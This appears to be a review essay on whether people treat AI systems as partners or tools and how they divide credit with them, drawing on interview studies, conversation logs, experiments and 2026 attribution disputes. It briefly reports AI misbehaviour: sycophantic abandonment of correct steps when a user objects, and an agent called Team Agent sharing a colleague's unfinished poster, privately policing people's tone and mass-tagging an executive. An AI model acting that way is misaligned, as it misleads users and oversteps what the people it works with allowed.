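| AI as partner | The AI adjusted to her objection, but may have aimed only to satisfy her. | Turturean and the model hardly interacted before the first proof. The copies of the model may have been partners to one another. | A shared end and mutual adjustment, plus a joint commitment on Gilbert's theory | AI systems that abandon correct steps whenever a user objects |
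| Person and AI as one knower | She checked too much for the AI to be part of her mind on the classical conditions, and the pair had no beliefs apart from hers. | The company, or perhaps the set of copies, is a better candidate than Turturean and the model as a pair. | Membership in a group with its own beliefs and goals; a mere part of one's mind is not a collaborator | Cases in which the person's and the AI's separate contributions explain everything the pair does |

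## What leads users to treat an AI as a partner

Most people who work with an AI start treating it as a tool or a partner without asking which view is right. There are two main explanations for why some treat it as a partner. One is that they respond to what the AI contributes, such as an idea they hadn't thought of. The other is that they respond to how its makers present it, for example by giving it a name or a friendly manner, or by calling it a "teammate".

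The evidence is hard to compare because studies measure different things. Some record what people call an AI, some ask people whether it feels like a partner, and some observe how people divide work with it. These measures can give different results. Even one person's words can vary, as when the mathematician described the AI differently to her friend and in her paper.

### Five relationships among academics

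In *Classifying Epistemic Relationships in Human-AI Interaction*, Yang and Ma (2025) analyzed interviews with 31 academics about their use of AI in research and teaching. They coded how each academic assessed the AI, what kind of trust they placed in it, how they saw their own standing as a knower, what they used the AI for, and which metaphors they chose for it. They found five types of relationship, which they call epistemic abstention, instrumental reliance, contingent delegation, co-agency collaboration and authority displacement.

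Judging by these labels and dimensions, co-agency differs from neighboring categories mainly in whose judgment counts. In instrumental reliance, the academic uses the AI to get something done and remains the only judge of the result. In co-agency, the AI's contributions help shape what the academic thinks, but the academic can still assess and reject them. When the AI displaces the academic's authority, its judgment replaces theirs.

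The mathematician was probably in a co-agency relationship with the model when it led her to determinants and she found the gap in its proof. She was closer to contingent delegation when she had it translate the lemma for the proof checker and then read the translation herself. The patient who believes whatever a chatbot writes about a rare disease has let it displace their own judgment, even if they would never call it a partner.

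The published version, Yang and Ma's *Towards a typology of epistemic relationships in human–AI interaction* (2026), emphasizes that these relationships depend on the practice involved. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) summarizes them as varying with task, domain and expertise. This is evidence that presentation alone doesn't explain why users treat an AI as a partner, because a chatbot has the same name and manner whether an academic asks it to format references or criticize a theory.

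Interviews are good for finding out what kinds of relationship people recognize, but 31 of them can't show how common each kind is. They also record what academics say about their work, which may differ from what they do. The coding includes metaphors, so the classification depends partly on what people call the AI and can't independently test whether people who call an AI a colleague also work with it as one.

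### Does a partner have to know more?

One hypothesis is that software engineers adopt a partner mindset toward an AI they think knows more than they do, and treat it as a tool if they think it knows less. Perceived contribution would then be the cause. This is somewhat plausible, since there is little point in consulting a partner who has nothing to add. But a user who thinks the AI knows more might instead defer to it, which would be authority displacement and not partnership, and a user who thinks it knows less might treat it as a trainee rather than a tool.

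Engineers' instructions to their AI agents don't fit neatly into either half of the hypothesis. *From Correctness to Collaboration* (Dong, Sampath and colleagues, 2025) identifies 15 kinds of desired behavior in 91 files of standing instructions for a coding agent, each from a different project at a global technology company. Many of the rules are plain orders, such as to follow a style guide or to put shared components in a particular folder, and one of the 15 kinds is doing strictly what the user asked. Under other rules, the agent should ask for help when it is stuck, propose a plan and discuss the trade-offs, and learn from feedback.

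Nobody writes rules of this second sort for a compiler. The engineers seem to want the agent to act like a colleague in some ways while also following orders, so a partner mindset and a tool mindset can coexist in one file. But the files are evidence of what engineers want from the agent, not of how they see it. Engineers presumably write rules mostly about things the agent gets wrong without them, so a rule about asking for help may mean that the agent rarely asked.

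For *Exploring Human-AI Collaboration Using Mental Models of Early Adopters* (2025), Naik, Toombs and colleagues interviewed 13 Microsoft developers who were early users of systems in which several AI agents work together. The developers thought of these systems as "teams" whose members had roles such as assistant or reviewer. But they were also building such systems, so the word may describe how they had divided the work among the agents more than whether they saw the agents as colleagues.

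### Who leads in conversations with Claude

What people do with an AI is easier to observe than what they think of it. Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, analyzed 249,834 conversations that people had with Anthropic's chatbot Claude in April and May 2026. To protect users' privacy, an AI model sorted the conversations and the researchers saw only grouped results. One of their measures is a five-point scale of human agency:

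1. The AI acts alone.
2. The human gives minimal input.
3. The human and the AI are equal partners.
4. The human leads and the AI assists.
5. The human is in complete control.

The human led with the AI's help in 72% of conversations, and the two levels with the least human control together made up 18.2%. Equal partnership was rare, since it and complete human control together accounted for just under 10%. Shao and colleagues call the most common pattern "human-led collaboration", but also write that these users engage the AI "as a tool they direct". If both descriptions fit the same behavior, we can't determine which is right by counting how often it occurs.

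The division of labor varied a lot with the task. The AI did all or nearly all of the work in 58.7% of conversations about making slide presentations, compared with 4.2% of those about fixing consumer hardware and 4.9% of those about personal medical guidance. The scale measures who drives the conversation, so a patient who asks every question and believes every answer could count as leading while handing over all authority in Yang and Ma's sense.

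Shao and colleagues also found that users reworked the AI's output to fit their own needs more often than they did anything else with it. Users left it unchanged in 21% of conversations about trivial tasks, and in 13% when errors would have severe or irreversible consequences. These high-stakes conversations were also longer, averaging 12.4 turns compared with 6.5. By contrast, *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* cites a 2022 study by Kapania and colleagues in which users in India often treated AI judgments as correct and safe whatever the stakes. Both findings can be true, since someone may ask more questions about an important matter and still believe all the answers.

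The pattern is less reassuring at the highest level of stakes, where reworking fell to 52%, from a peak of 60% one level below, and users more often just asked for explanations. They may have been checking more carefully, or they may have lacked the knowledge to do much more than try to understand the material, as many people do with a contract or a tax filing.

About half of the conversations contained some friction, meaning anything that slowed the user's progress, such as a vague request or a wrong answer. Users usually tried to fix the problem. When they challenged the model's reasoning, the friction led to clarification, refinement or learning in 81.5% of cases. This is the study's best sign of the mutual adjustment that joint action requires, but it is not strong evidence of a shared aim, because sycophancy could also produce some of these outcomes.

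A comparison of 19 countries is more informative about causes. Claude taught or explained things at about the same rate regardless of how well a country's government was prepared for AI. But users in better-prepared countries more often tried to understand the output (a correlation of 0.54) and less often used it directly (−0.46). Users in all the countries had the same product, with the same name and manner. With so few countries, many other differences could explain these correlations, but they suggest that how people treat an AI depends partly on the people themselves, and not only on what the AI contributes or how it is presented.

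The conversations came from the ordinary chatbot. Conversations from Anthropic's agentic products, such as Claude Code, in which the model works for longer on its own, would probably show less human leadership. To test the sorting, the researchers compared the model's labels with their own on only ten public conversations for each measure. They found 56% agreement at first and revised the instructions until the two agreed on all ten. Perfect agreement on the examples used for the revisions is weak evidence that the labels are accurate for the other quarter of a million conversations. The researchers also did not ask users whether Claude felt like a partner.

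### What scientists ask ChatGPT to do

The Claude study covers many kinds of tasks, from recipes to contracts. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) looks at inquiry in particular, using more than half a million research messages from 1,819 scientists who had joined a program that gives academics free access to ChatGPT. Reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's messages. According to OpenAI's summary of the study, which has the same title, 68% of the scientists also used ChatGPT to develop research ideas.

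In messages about ideas, scientists provided the starting point about three times as often as they asked ChatGPT for one. According to 智东西's *科学家拿AI干什么？* (2026), a Chinese report on the study, scientists supplied a specific question and asked for help with it in about 35% of these messages, and asked ChatGPT to improve an existing idea in about 36%. They asked it to suggest research questions in about 23%. The remaining 6% fitted none of these categories.

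Liao and colleagues add that the roles depend on the stage of the work. Scientists who were still looking for a direction often asked the AI what to investigate, while those working on a particular question usually supplied the question themselves and asked the AI to refine or evaluate it. The 23% are the most interesting case for the partner view because they asked the AI which ends to consider, whereas someone taking Strasser and Wilby's AI-stance treats an AI as having nothing to contribute about ends.

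Scientists who ask an AI for suggestions may not adopt them. *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI* (许, 2026) reports that Liao told the journal *Nature* that an important open question is how many AI-generated ideas end up in published papers. Two scientists could send the same kind of message, asking an AI to suggest twenty questions, and use the answers differently. One who drops them all is using the AI somewhat as a writer uses a random-word generator, while one who spends two years on the third suggestion has let it shape the inquiry.

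*Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026) describes a survey in which 6,749 scientists rated ideas that language models had generated from the scientists' own recent papers. They preferred ideas that resembled their own, and cared more about whether an idea was likely to be true than whether it was new. If this is how people judge contributions in practice, an AI may seem most like a good partner when it develops what its user already thinks. The determinants in the working session would then have been less appealing, at least until the proof worked. But scientists have nothing at stake when they rate an idea on a survey, and they may be more open to strange suggestions when their own approach has been failing for a week.

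The scientists in Liao and colleagues' study asked ChatGPT to clarify, check or revise its output after about a third of their requests. The rate was highest for writing and communication, at 38%. Within each type of task, they followed up more often when the request called for more scientific expertise. This resembles how a competent person handles a junior colleague's draft, but people also adjust an instrument more often when the measurement is difficult.

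The other two-thirds of requests are harder to interpret, because a scientist who asks nothing further may have accepted the answer, given up on it or checked it elsewhere. In an accompanying survey of 251 participants, 45.4% cited the time it takes to check and correct output as a difficulty, so a lot of checking probably happens outside the conversation. Follow-up messages therefore measure how much people discuss the work with the AI, not how much they trust it.

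These scientists had all signed up for the program, so they were presumably more enthusiastic about AI than most of their colleagues. An automatic classifier sorted the messages without anyone reading them, which protected the scientists' privacy but meant nobody could check the sorting by hand. All three researchers work for or are paid by OpenAI. Still, the basic pattern is credible, because Shao and colleagues found a similar one with another company's chatbot and a much broader group of users. In both studies, people mostly led the work and kept adjusting what they got.

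### What makes an AI seem like a teammate

AI companies describe their products as both collaborators and tools, so a scientist who reads their descriptions would have trouble saying which the products are meant to be. OpenAI (2026) titled a January report *AI as a Scientific Collaborator*. Later that year, OpenAI's *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* described putting "powerful tools" in researchers' hands while "keeping them in control". MITテクノロジーレビュー's *AIを「発見の主体」に据えるAI企業、科学の営みとのずれ* reports that AI companies now present their systems as discoverers in their own right rather than as instruments like a microscope.

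Psychologists have tried to break the impression of partnership into parts. Wynne and Lyons (2018), in *An Integrative Model of Autonomous Agent Teammate-Likeness*, define teammate-likeness as the degree to which a person perceives an autonomous system as a teammate rather than a mere tool. In their model, this perception has six components:

- The system seems able to decide and act for itself.
- It seems to mean well.
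- The person and the system seem to depend on each other for the task.
- It seems to build a relationship that goes beyond the task.
- It communicates richly.
- The two seem to share an understanding of the work.

The model covers both what an AI contributes to the work and how it presents itself. The components about acting, mutual dependence and shared understanding mostly concern the work, while a developer could produce much of the impression of goodwill, relationship and rich communication with a few lines of instructions about tone. All six components are perceptions, so a high score is evidence that users see the AI as a partner, but not that they are justified in doing so.

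*Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) distinguishes perceived cooperativity, which concerns what a partner is like during one activity, from "teaming perception", a sense of being a team that grows out of mutual support and the AI's helpful contributions. According to the paper, people must perceive the AI as having agency before they can see themselves and the AI as a team, and being part of a team takes more than seeing someone else as a teammate. The mathematician might therefore rate the model as very cooperative after one afternoon and still not feel that they were a team.

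### Experiments on labels and roles

Surveys and logs can't separate the effect of what a system contributes from the effect of how it is presented, because systems that do more for their users often also have a friendlier manner. An experiment can hold the contribution fixed and change only what people are told about the system. In the classic example, *Can Computers Be Teammates?* (1996), Nass, Fogg and Moon had people rank items by their usefulness for surviving in a desert, discuss the ranking with a computer, and rank the items again. Some participants were told that they and the computer belonged to the same color-coded team. Separately, some were told that they would be evaluated together with the computer, and others that they would be evaluated on their own work alone.

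The shared color made no difference. But people who expected a joint evaluation felt more like part of a team, thought the computer's information was better and friendlier, and changed their rankings more to agree with it. The computer's part in the task was the same for everyone, so its contribution can't explain the difference.

This supports the presentation side, although what people believed about their shared stakes mattered, rather than a catchy label. The experiment measured both feelings and behavior, and the two moved together. The program was far simpler than a chatbot, which shows how easily people can come to feel that a machine is on their side. The experiment can't show how long that feeling would last if the machine kept giving bad advice.

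Later experiments use systems that can act on their own. *Out of sync* (2026) placed an AI teammate called Alex Ivy in 17 teams of undergraduates for five weekly sessions. In some teams Alex challenged ideas, for instance by asking "what if" when the group was about to agree. In others it supported people, for instance by inviting a silent member to speak. Both versions spoke without waiting to be addressed. Since both had the same name and counted as teammates, comparing them can show how the AI's role affects students' perceptions, but not how the teammate label does. With 17 teams, the experiment is also unlikely to detect anything but a large difference.

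Competence may matter more than warmth when people say what they want from an AI teammate. *How Voice and Helpfulness Shape Perceptions in Human-Agent Teams* (2023) cites a study by Zhang, McNeese, Freeman and Musick in which AI experts rated skill or intelligence as an AI teammate's most important attribute. But asking experts what they want doesn't test what would lead them to treat an AI as a partner. The paper also cites earlier evidence that people tend to find AI teammates competent but lacking in warmth, which suggests that adding warmth would be the obvious way to make an AI seem like a partner.

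Hughes and Habli reviewed 53 experiments on human-AI teaming and found that nearly half of the work on AI "teammates" involved one person and one AI, with the person always initiating the action. The AI in these studies is an assistant, so the findings may apply only to assistants. Many experiments also bring strangers together for a short artificial task. Researchers have to place an AI in an office to learn what happens when it joins people who already work together.

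### An AI teammate in real teams

Researchers at Google instructed an AI system called Team Agent to be friendly and sociable so that people would engage with it as a teammate and not merely as a tool. *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (Qadri, Denton and colleagues, 2026) describes its deployment in more than 20 teams at a large technology company, where it produced over 11,000 responses in five months. It had its own account and took part in group chats, shared documents and bug reports. It could also act without a request, for instance by scheduling a meeting when a chat suggested that one was needed.

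One of the 17 Team Agent users interviewed called it a "lifesaver". People generally accepted its help with a team's background work, such as summarizing discussions, filing bugs and finding documents. When a technical lead asked it for a good design document, it found one that a colleague had posted a month earlier and everyone had overlooked. The lead approved the document. Team Agent also found a software problem using an approach that one user thought no human would have tried.

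They also accepted some attempts to manage their conversations. When two people were dominating a channel with 1,500 members, Team Agent suggested they move to a side thread, and another member thought it handled this well.

Much of what they resisted came from Team Agent's lack of information about how the team worked. It tagged a vice president in 16 separate engineering bugs. It treated successive versions of a document as contradictions and left a string of comments that interrupted many developers' work the next morning. When someone mentioned an unfinished poster that she was looking forward to showing her colleagues, Team Agent posted a link to it. She had stored the poster in a shared folder, and the system could not distinguish permission to open a file from permission to show it to everyone.

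Users also resisted being judged by Team Agent. Several were shocked when it privately messaged people about their tone, in one case because of a sarcastic joke. One said she now felt she had to be "super positive all the time". Some teams moved sensitive discussions, for example about hiring, to chats without the agent. But one manager could imagine welcoming its criticism if nobody else dared to speak, and another user wanted it to challenge people as a good program manager would.

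The agent's friendliness divided users more than anything else. One team gave its agent a name and female pronouns and spoke of its "soul". When an engineering lead publicly told another team's agent to stop talking, it privately asked the lead to raise such things in private, and a colleague concluded, "It has a feeling." But other users disliked the emojis, jokes and praise. One said that her teammates were humans and Team Agent was not. The developers gave every team's agent the same basic persona, although teams could customize it, so a persona does not have one predictable effect on whether people see the agent as a partner.

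Some users who were unimpressed with Team Agent called it a "failing apprentice" or a "talkative intern". These names express a low opinion of its competence but still compare it to a person, which also complicates the idea that users treat an AI as a tool when they think it knows less than they do. However, one user noticed that people will take time to explain things to a junior colleague, whereas they ask what value an agent brings when it needs help.

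Having some control over the agent's arrival and powers seems to have mattered more. Those who felt their team had chosen the experiment were patient with its mistakes, and one compared it to a puppy that was fun but not yet trustworthy. Another, who felt the company had "thrust" it on them, resented its interruptions. Several users said an agent should earn its freedom to act, starting with small tasks, as a new employee does. One team did this by limiting it to low-stakes work in its own chat, where people could correct any mistakes.

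This was difficult because the agent's abilities were so uneven. When a new colleague does one task well, people usually infer that they can do a similar one. Team Agent could be excellent at debugging and still get the social norms wrong, a combination that one user said is rare in humans. Users also couldn't tell where it had stored their feedback or whether it would remember it, so its promise to reply less often gave them little reason to expect fewer replies.

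Qadri and colleagues conclude that the choice between "tool" and "teammate" is too simple, and propose calling such agents a new kind of non-human organizational actor. The term captures a real effect that spreadsheets don't have. When Team Agent reacted to a request for help with an emoji, colleagues assumed that someone was dealing with the problem and did nothing. But the term describes how the agent affects other people, and it would apply equally to an office alarm that confused staff. It doesn't show whether the agent contributes to an inquiry as a collaborator does.

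The interviews can show in detail what people noticed and minded over weeks or months of real work, but not what share of users felt that way, because the researchers deliberately chose some people with positive attitudes and some with negative ones. There was also no comparison group using the same agent without its social features, so when a user says that the emojis put her off, we do not know whether she would have liked the agent without them or found something else to dislike. The interviewers worked for the same organization as the developers but did not share the raw interviews with them.

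### Conditions that recur

A few conditions come up in more than one kind of study, and they concern both contribution and presentation.

**Users are more likely to treat an AI as a partner when it does useful work and they can see that it is useful.** Team Agent's users valued it when it found a lost document or a hidden bug, and scientists keep going back to ChatGPT to develop their ideas. But scientists in the survey preferred AI ideas that resembled their own, so an AI could make an excellent suggestion and still not be treated as a partner because nobody saw that it was good.

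**Room to judge and redirect.** People led most conversations with Claude and usually reworked what it gave them. People resisted Team Agent less when they had a say in its role. This fits the idea that co-agency depends on people keeping their standing to judge the work. It also means that people may be most willing to call an AI a partner when it is not their equal.

Initiative that fits the work can lead users to treat an AI as a partner. A system that only answers when asked can seem cooperative, but it gives people less reason to see it as an agent. Team Agent seemed like a nuisance because it took initiative without a good sense of the situation. How much initiative people welcome probably depends on the system's record with them, which a chatbot that starts afresh each time cannot build up.

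**A sense of shared stakes** can lead users to treat an AI as a partner. The 1996 experiment produced this sense with a single instruction, and the users who saw Team Agent as their own team's project had something similar. Of the conditions that lead to partnership, this is the easiest for makers to create without improving the AI.

Names, voices and friendly messages seem to have less consistent effects. They made some people feel closer to Team Agent and drove others away, and a shared color had no effect in the 1996 study. Presentation can create a feeling of partnership, but it appears to work better when it changes what people believe about their relationship to the AI than when it gives the AI a personality.

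None of these studies records all three measures for the same people: what they call the agent, how they feel about it, and how often they act on or challenge its suggestions. A better test would record all three while giving similar teams the same agent under different descriptions and separately varying the quality of its work. If the description changed only what people called the agent and how they felt about it, a "teammate" label would be mostly harmless marketing, but if it also made them challenge the agent less, the label would be affecting what they come to believe.

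## How people divide credit between a person and an AI

People can call an AI a teammate without giving anything up, but sharing credit with it usually leaves less for them. How they divide credit is therefore a stricter test of whether they regard the AI as a collaborator than what they call it. In experiments, people tend to give an AI less credit than they would give a person for the same work. This could reflect prejudice against machines, or a machine could in fact deserve less credit.

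### The same contribution from an AI and from a colleague

In *Which Contributions Deserve Credit?*, He, Houde and Weisz (2025) surveyed 155 office workers at their own company, IBM. Each participant imagined writing a text at work with a partner, described to about half of them as an "AI system" and to the others as a human "colleague". The survey listed 17 contributions the partner might make, which differed in kind (such as correcting spelling or adding new ideas), amount (from a few sentences to the whole text) and initiative (whether the partner waited for a request, and whether it wrote text or only made recommendations).

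For each item, participants chose how to divide credit, and the researchers converted the choice to a score from −3 to 3. A score of −3 means the participant is the sole author, −2 means the partner gets an acknowledgment, −1 means the partner is a secondary author, 0 means the two are equal, and 3 means the partner is the sole author.

| What the partner did | AI partner | Human partner | Significant difference? |
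|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected spelling and grammar | −2.74 | −2.15 | Yes |
| Elaborated on existing ideas | −1.17 | −0.69 | Yes |
| Added new ideas | −1.03 | −0.79 | No |
| Wrote about half of the text | −0.67 | −0.16 | Yes |
| Turned the participant's notes into a text | −0.04 | 0.17 | No |
| Wrote the complete text when asked | 1.85 | 2.47 | Yes |
| Wrote the complete text without being asked | 2.48 | 2.04 | No |

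People gave the AI significantly less credit than a colleague for 11 of the 17 contributions, with differences of 0.3 to 0.65 points. They typically made a colleague who did half of the writing an equal author, but made an AI that did the same a secondary author. For correcting spelling, they acknowledged a colleague but gave an AI no credit.

Respondents did not discount all of the AI's contributions equally, however. They rated an AI that added new ideas as a secondary author, only slightly below a colleague who did the same. If people judged the working session this way, they would give the AI that suggested determinants nearly as much credit as a human who had suggested them, though the survey was about writing, not mathematics.

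The AI also got significantly more credit for a complete text when it wrote one on its own initiative than when asked, whereas a human colleague got no extra credit for initiative. One participant explained that an AI would not have written the article "without my drive in the process". This view is close to Strasser and Wilby's AI-stance, in which the person supplies the goals and the AI only the means.

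Each group had fewer than 80 people, so the survey could easily have missed a small difference, and the "No" entries in the table don't show that people treat the two partners equally. The participants all worked for one technology company, and nearly a third of them developed, designed or studied generative AI as part of their job. They were also imagining the situation, and one of them believed an AI could not write anything before a human did.

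The scale also let participants give the AI less credit only by keeping more for themselves. Formosa, Bankins and colleagues (2024), in *Can ChatGPT be an author?*, avoided this by having 602 people judge an author and an assistant separately. The author was writing a short novel with a low, medium or high level of help from a person or an AI. Participants' ratings of the author's authorship and responsibility depended on the amount of help, but not on whether it came from a person or an AI. However, they gave human assistants more credit than AI assistants for the same level of help.

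So the credit an AI doesn't get does not seem to go to the person it helped. Selfishness is a less likely explanation for giving the AI less credit, since these participants were judging a stranger's novel and had nothing to gain. They also thought it more important to disclose a human's help than an AI's, perhaps because they felt that an author who hides a human helper wrongs the helper as well as the reader. If disclosure were only for the reader's benefit, one might expect them to find it more important to disclose an AI's help.

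### Credit and blame for the person who used the AI

In *Credit and blame for AI–generated content*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) studied how using an AI affects the credit a user gets. They had 1,802 people in the United Kingdom, the United States, China and Singapore read about Robin, who skims a blog post and then publishes it. Robin had produced the post by hand, with a standard language model such as ChatGPT, or with a model fine-tuned on Robin's earlier writing. The post was full of either useful information or harmful disinformation. Participants rated how much credit or blame Robin deserved, from 0 to 100.

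Robin received less credit for using the standard model than for writing by hand. The difference was 18.5 points in the United Kingdom, 24.7 in the United States and 11.8 in China. A programming error spoiled the comparison in Singapore. With the personalized model, Robin got about as much credit as for writing by hand, and the gap of 4 to 7 points was not statistically significant.

The pattern was different for blame. American and Chinese participants blamed Robin about equally whether or not Robin used an AI, and British participants blamed Robin 11 to 13 points more for using one.

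Effort is a better explanation for the credit ratings than dislike of machine-written text. Dislike can't explain them, because a model wrote the post in both cases and Robin lost much credit only with the standard one. Effort has to include past effort, though, since Robin did equally little on the day with either model. Some participants gave effort as their reason, and one American wrote that the model "did all of the work". Effort would also explain why participants still blamed Robin, since publishing a post without checking it takes no work but is still careless.

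The results Earp and colleagues found fit the instrument view at least as well as the idea that people see the AI as a collaborator who takes some of the credit. They did not ask how much credit the AI deserved. People also give less credit for a sum done on a calculator, and they still blame the accountant if the figure is wrong.

### Authorship before and after ChatGPT

If people withheld credit from AI because it was unfamiliar, they should have given it more credit after ChatGPT appeared. For *Revisiting computer authorship*, Henrickson and Leppänen (2026) gave nearly the same online survey to 500 people in the winter of 2017–2018 and 200 in the winter of 2024–2025. Participants read a short news story about Finnish municipal elections under the byline "Valtteri". They learned in stages that Valtteri was a bot and that a research team had developed it, and at each stage they said who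 the author was.

After participants learned about the developers, 37.2% of the earlier group and 35% of the later group named the program, Valtteri, as the author. The share who named the research team that developed it fell from 17.8% to 7%, while the share who thought it impossible to name any author rose from 27.4% to 38%. One participant pointed out that nobody calls Bic the author of what someone writes with a Bic pen.

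The later group was more educated, and educated people were more likely to say that the story had no identifiable author. But that answer became more common among people with and without a postgraduate degree, so the difference in education probably doesn't explain the whole rise. Neither group represented the public, because the researchers recruited mostly through social media and academic mailing lists. Valtteri was also an older kind of program that had not learned from data. It had no human co-writer apart from a translator of party names, so the survey shows more about whether people will call a program an author than about how they would divide credit with one.

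### Credit that people forget or hide

Participants in all these studies were told exactly what the AI had done. In real work, people have to remember this, and they are often wrong. For *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2026) had 184 people think of solutions to problems such as plastic waste in the ocean and then write a sentence about each solution. Participants used a chatbot for both steps, one or neither. A week later, they saw the sentences again, mixed with new ones, and tried to recall which ideas and sentences they had produced with the chatbot.

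Participants did worst when the idea and the writing came from different sources. Their odds of naming the right source for an idea, compared with work they had done entirely alone, were 95% lower when the chatbot had the idea and the person wrote it up, and 86% lower when the person had the idea and the chatbot wrote it up. For example, someone who is right about their unaided work 90% of the time has odds of 9 to 1. Cutting those odds by 95% leaves 0.45 to 1, which means being right about 31% of the time. Participants also overestimated their accuracy, by 12% for ideas and 6% for sentences.

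These mistakes can lead people to claim too much credit, by forgetting that an idea came from the chatbot, or too little, by wrongly remembering that they used it. The lemma in the working session belongs to the group with the worst results, because the AI had the idea and the mathematician worked through it herself. If she writes her paper months later without rereading the conversation, she may sincerely remember the idea of using determinants as her own.

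People may also understate the AI's part even while describing it. In *Who's driving?*, Vintar, Brglez and colleagues studied 125 interviews that Anthropic had conducted, using an AI interviewer, with creative professionals such as writers, designers and filmmakers. They noticed that some people described handing much of a project to an AI and then insisted that they made all the decisions. To measure this, they labeled recurring phrases as expressing either human or AI agency. The AI's share was high when people described their work process and lower when they said who was in control.

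The interviewer's questions could have produced much of this pattern. People asked how AI fits into their work tend to talk about using AI, and all such sentences counted as AI agency, while people asked who drives the creative decisions tend to talk about deciding. Vintar and colleagues also had other creative professionals judge each interview, which is a better check. They conclude that people often underestimate the AI's contribution, but its true share is sometimes ambiguous.

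They suggest that many of these people are deceiving themselves. That may be true of some, but a person can make all the decisions without doing the work, as a film director can without acting in a scene. A person who claims control is mistaken only if the AI made decisions that the person didn't notice. *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions* (2026) looks for such decisions by tracing how a person and an AI shape the goals of a piece of work, as well as who wrote which words. *When No One Owns the Judgment* (2026) reports findings suggesting that AI may have little influence on the overall direction but more on detailed requirements and small choices, and that users don't always recognize this.

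Some people know what the AI did but don't disclose it. Fang and Lee (2025) write in *What Shapes Writers' Decisions to Disclose AI Use?* that writers are far less likely to credit an AI than a human collaborator. They list possible reasons, including fear that readers will think less of the work and confidence that nobody will notice. In an earlier study cited by He and colleagues, people did not consider themselves the owners of text that an AI had written, but were still less likely to declare an AI's help than a person's. A missing acknowledgment is therefore weak evidence of what a writer thinks the AI deserves.

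### The dispute over the Navier–Stokes proof

Two public disputes in 2026 were about the opposite error of giving an AI too much credit. The first concerned the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. A Millennium Prize problem in mathematics asks whether a smooth flow can break down, for instance by reaching infinite speed. On September 8, OpenAI published a proof that a smooth flow can break down when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. According to Live Science, about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours.

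The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had been working on an approach related to OpenAI's Navier-Stokes proof. Alpöge works at Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI. Voss (2026), in *AI Ethics Row Over OpenAI's Navier-Stokes Proof*, reports that the pair developed their approach partly with OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, and said it might have influenced OpenAI's result without attribution. Buckmaster told Live Science that OpenAI took up the method after hearing about their unpublished work.

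Mills (2026) reports in *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* that OpenAI denied any ties to other research. The company said that it had not seen the pair's work and that Buckmaster's recent prompts to its coding tool could not have influenced its model. Washenko (2026), in *What's going on with OpenAI and the Navier-Stokes controversy?*, called the credit for the achievement "murky".

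The human work could have led the AI in two ways. The model could have learned from the pair's conversations with Codex, which OpenAI denied in its statement about the prompts. Or people at OpenAI could have heard that a certain approach looked promising and pointed the agents toward it. In that case, the agents might have done all of the proving and still have gotten their direction from other people. Even a rumor can be valuable, because knowing that good mathematicians expect a problem to be solved is a reason to spend 88 hours of computing on it.

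In Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), the Oxford mathematician András Juhász argues that people should discuss competition separately from attribution and from the handling of ideas shared in confidence. He notes that mathematicians have always scooped one another, sometimes without meaning to, though he doesn't excuse OpenAI's conduct. Someone can forget a conversation and later "rediscover" the idea from it, much as a model might if the conversation were in its training data. He does not claim this happened with Navier–Stokes.

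OpenAI was free to race to solve a famous open problem, and a late start would not make its proof any less its own. But if it took the method from someone else, it owed them credit even if it won the race fairly. Voss reports that 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honors in mathematics, signed an open letter criticizing AI companies on several of these points, including putting speed ahead of attribution.

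In November, Buckmaster and Alpöge released a proof that a flow can break down even with no outside force. This makes it more credible that they had a good approach in September, though it can't show what OpenAI knew then. The mathematician Terence Tao describes their proof as heavily AI-assisted, so they too have to decide how much credit to give a machine.

### The dispute over the CRISPR-like system

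CRISPR is a bacterial defense system that biologists have adapted to edit genes. In September 2026, Anthropic said that its AI agents had found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR. *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (Hunt, 2026) reports that about 950 copies of Claude searched DNA databases for 21 hours. Nobody yet knew what the system does, so the only credit to divide was for noticing it.

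Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, said this was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work by the Copenhagen team. The team had shared that work with Claude while using Claude for research. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team could not read them, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026).

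If that is right, the finding did not leak through Claude. But Mestre had not alleged deliberate copying. Hunt reports that Mestre thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested, a possibility Anthropic did not address in its reply. Both sides could be right if biologists at Anthropic used published research to tell the agents roughly where to look. In that case, the Copenhagen team would have been unlucky, and "Claude-led" would still be a misleading description.

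The people in these disputes have different incentives from the participants in the experiments. Participants in He and colleagues' survey kept whatever credit they did not give to the AI. OpenAI and Anthropic sell AI systems, so a discovery a system made alone is better advertising than one their staff steered. Researchers who want credit for having the idea first have the opposite incentive. We should be cautious about either side's account until there is a record like Turturean's timeline of the Aaronson–Ambainis run, including the instructions people gave the agents. Such a record could show where the method came from but, as *When No One Owns the Judgment* argues, could not settle whether an AI's contribution should reduce anyone's professional credit.

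### Prejudice, or a view of what credit rewards

Prejudice alone does not seem to explain why people gave AI less credit, because it should have lowered the AI's credit for nearly everything it did. Instead, the reduction shrank or disappeared when the AI added ideas or acted without a request, and Robin lost little credit for using a personalized model. The review *When news is "written by artificial intelligence"* also found no uniform penalty across studies of how credible people find news they think an AI wrote. Credibility is different from credit, but a strong general hostility to AI would probably affect both.

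Some results do look like prejudice. One participant in He and colleagues' survey believed that an author must be a person unless an AI produced the entire text, which is more a rule about machines than a judgment of what this one did. The extra blame from British participants might also be prejudice, or they may have thought that trusting an unchecked AI is more reckless than trusting web pages. In that case, they were judging Robin's carelessness and not the AI.

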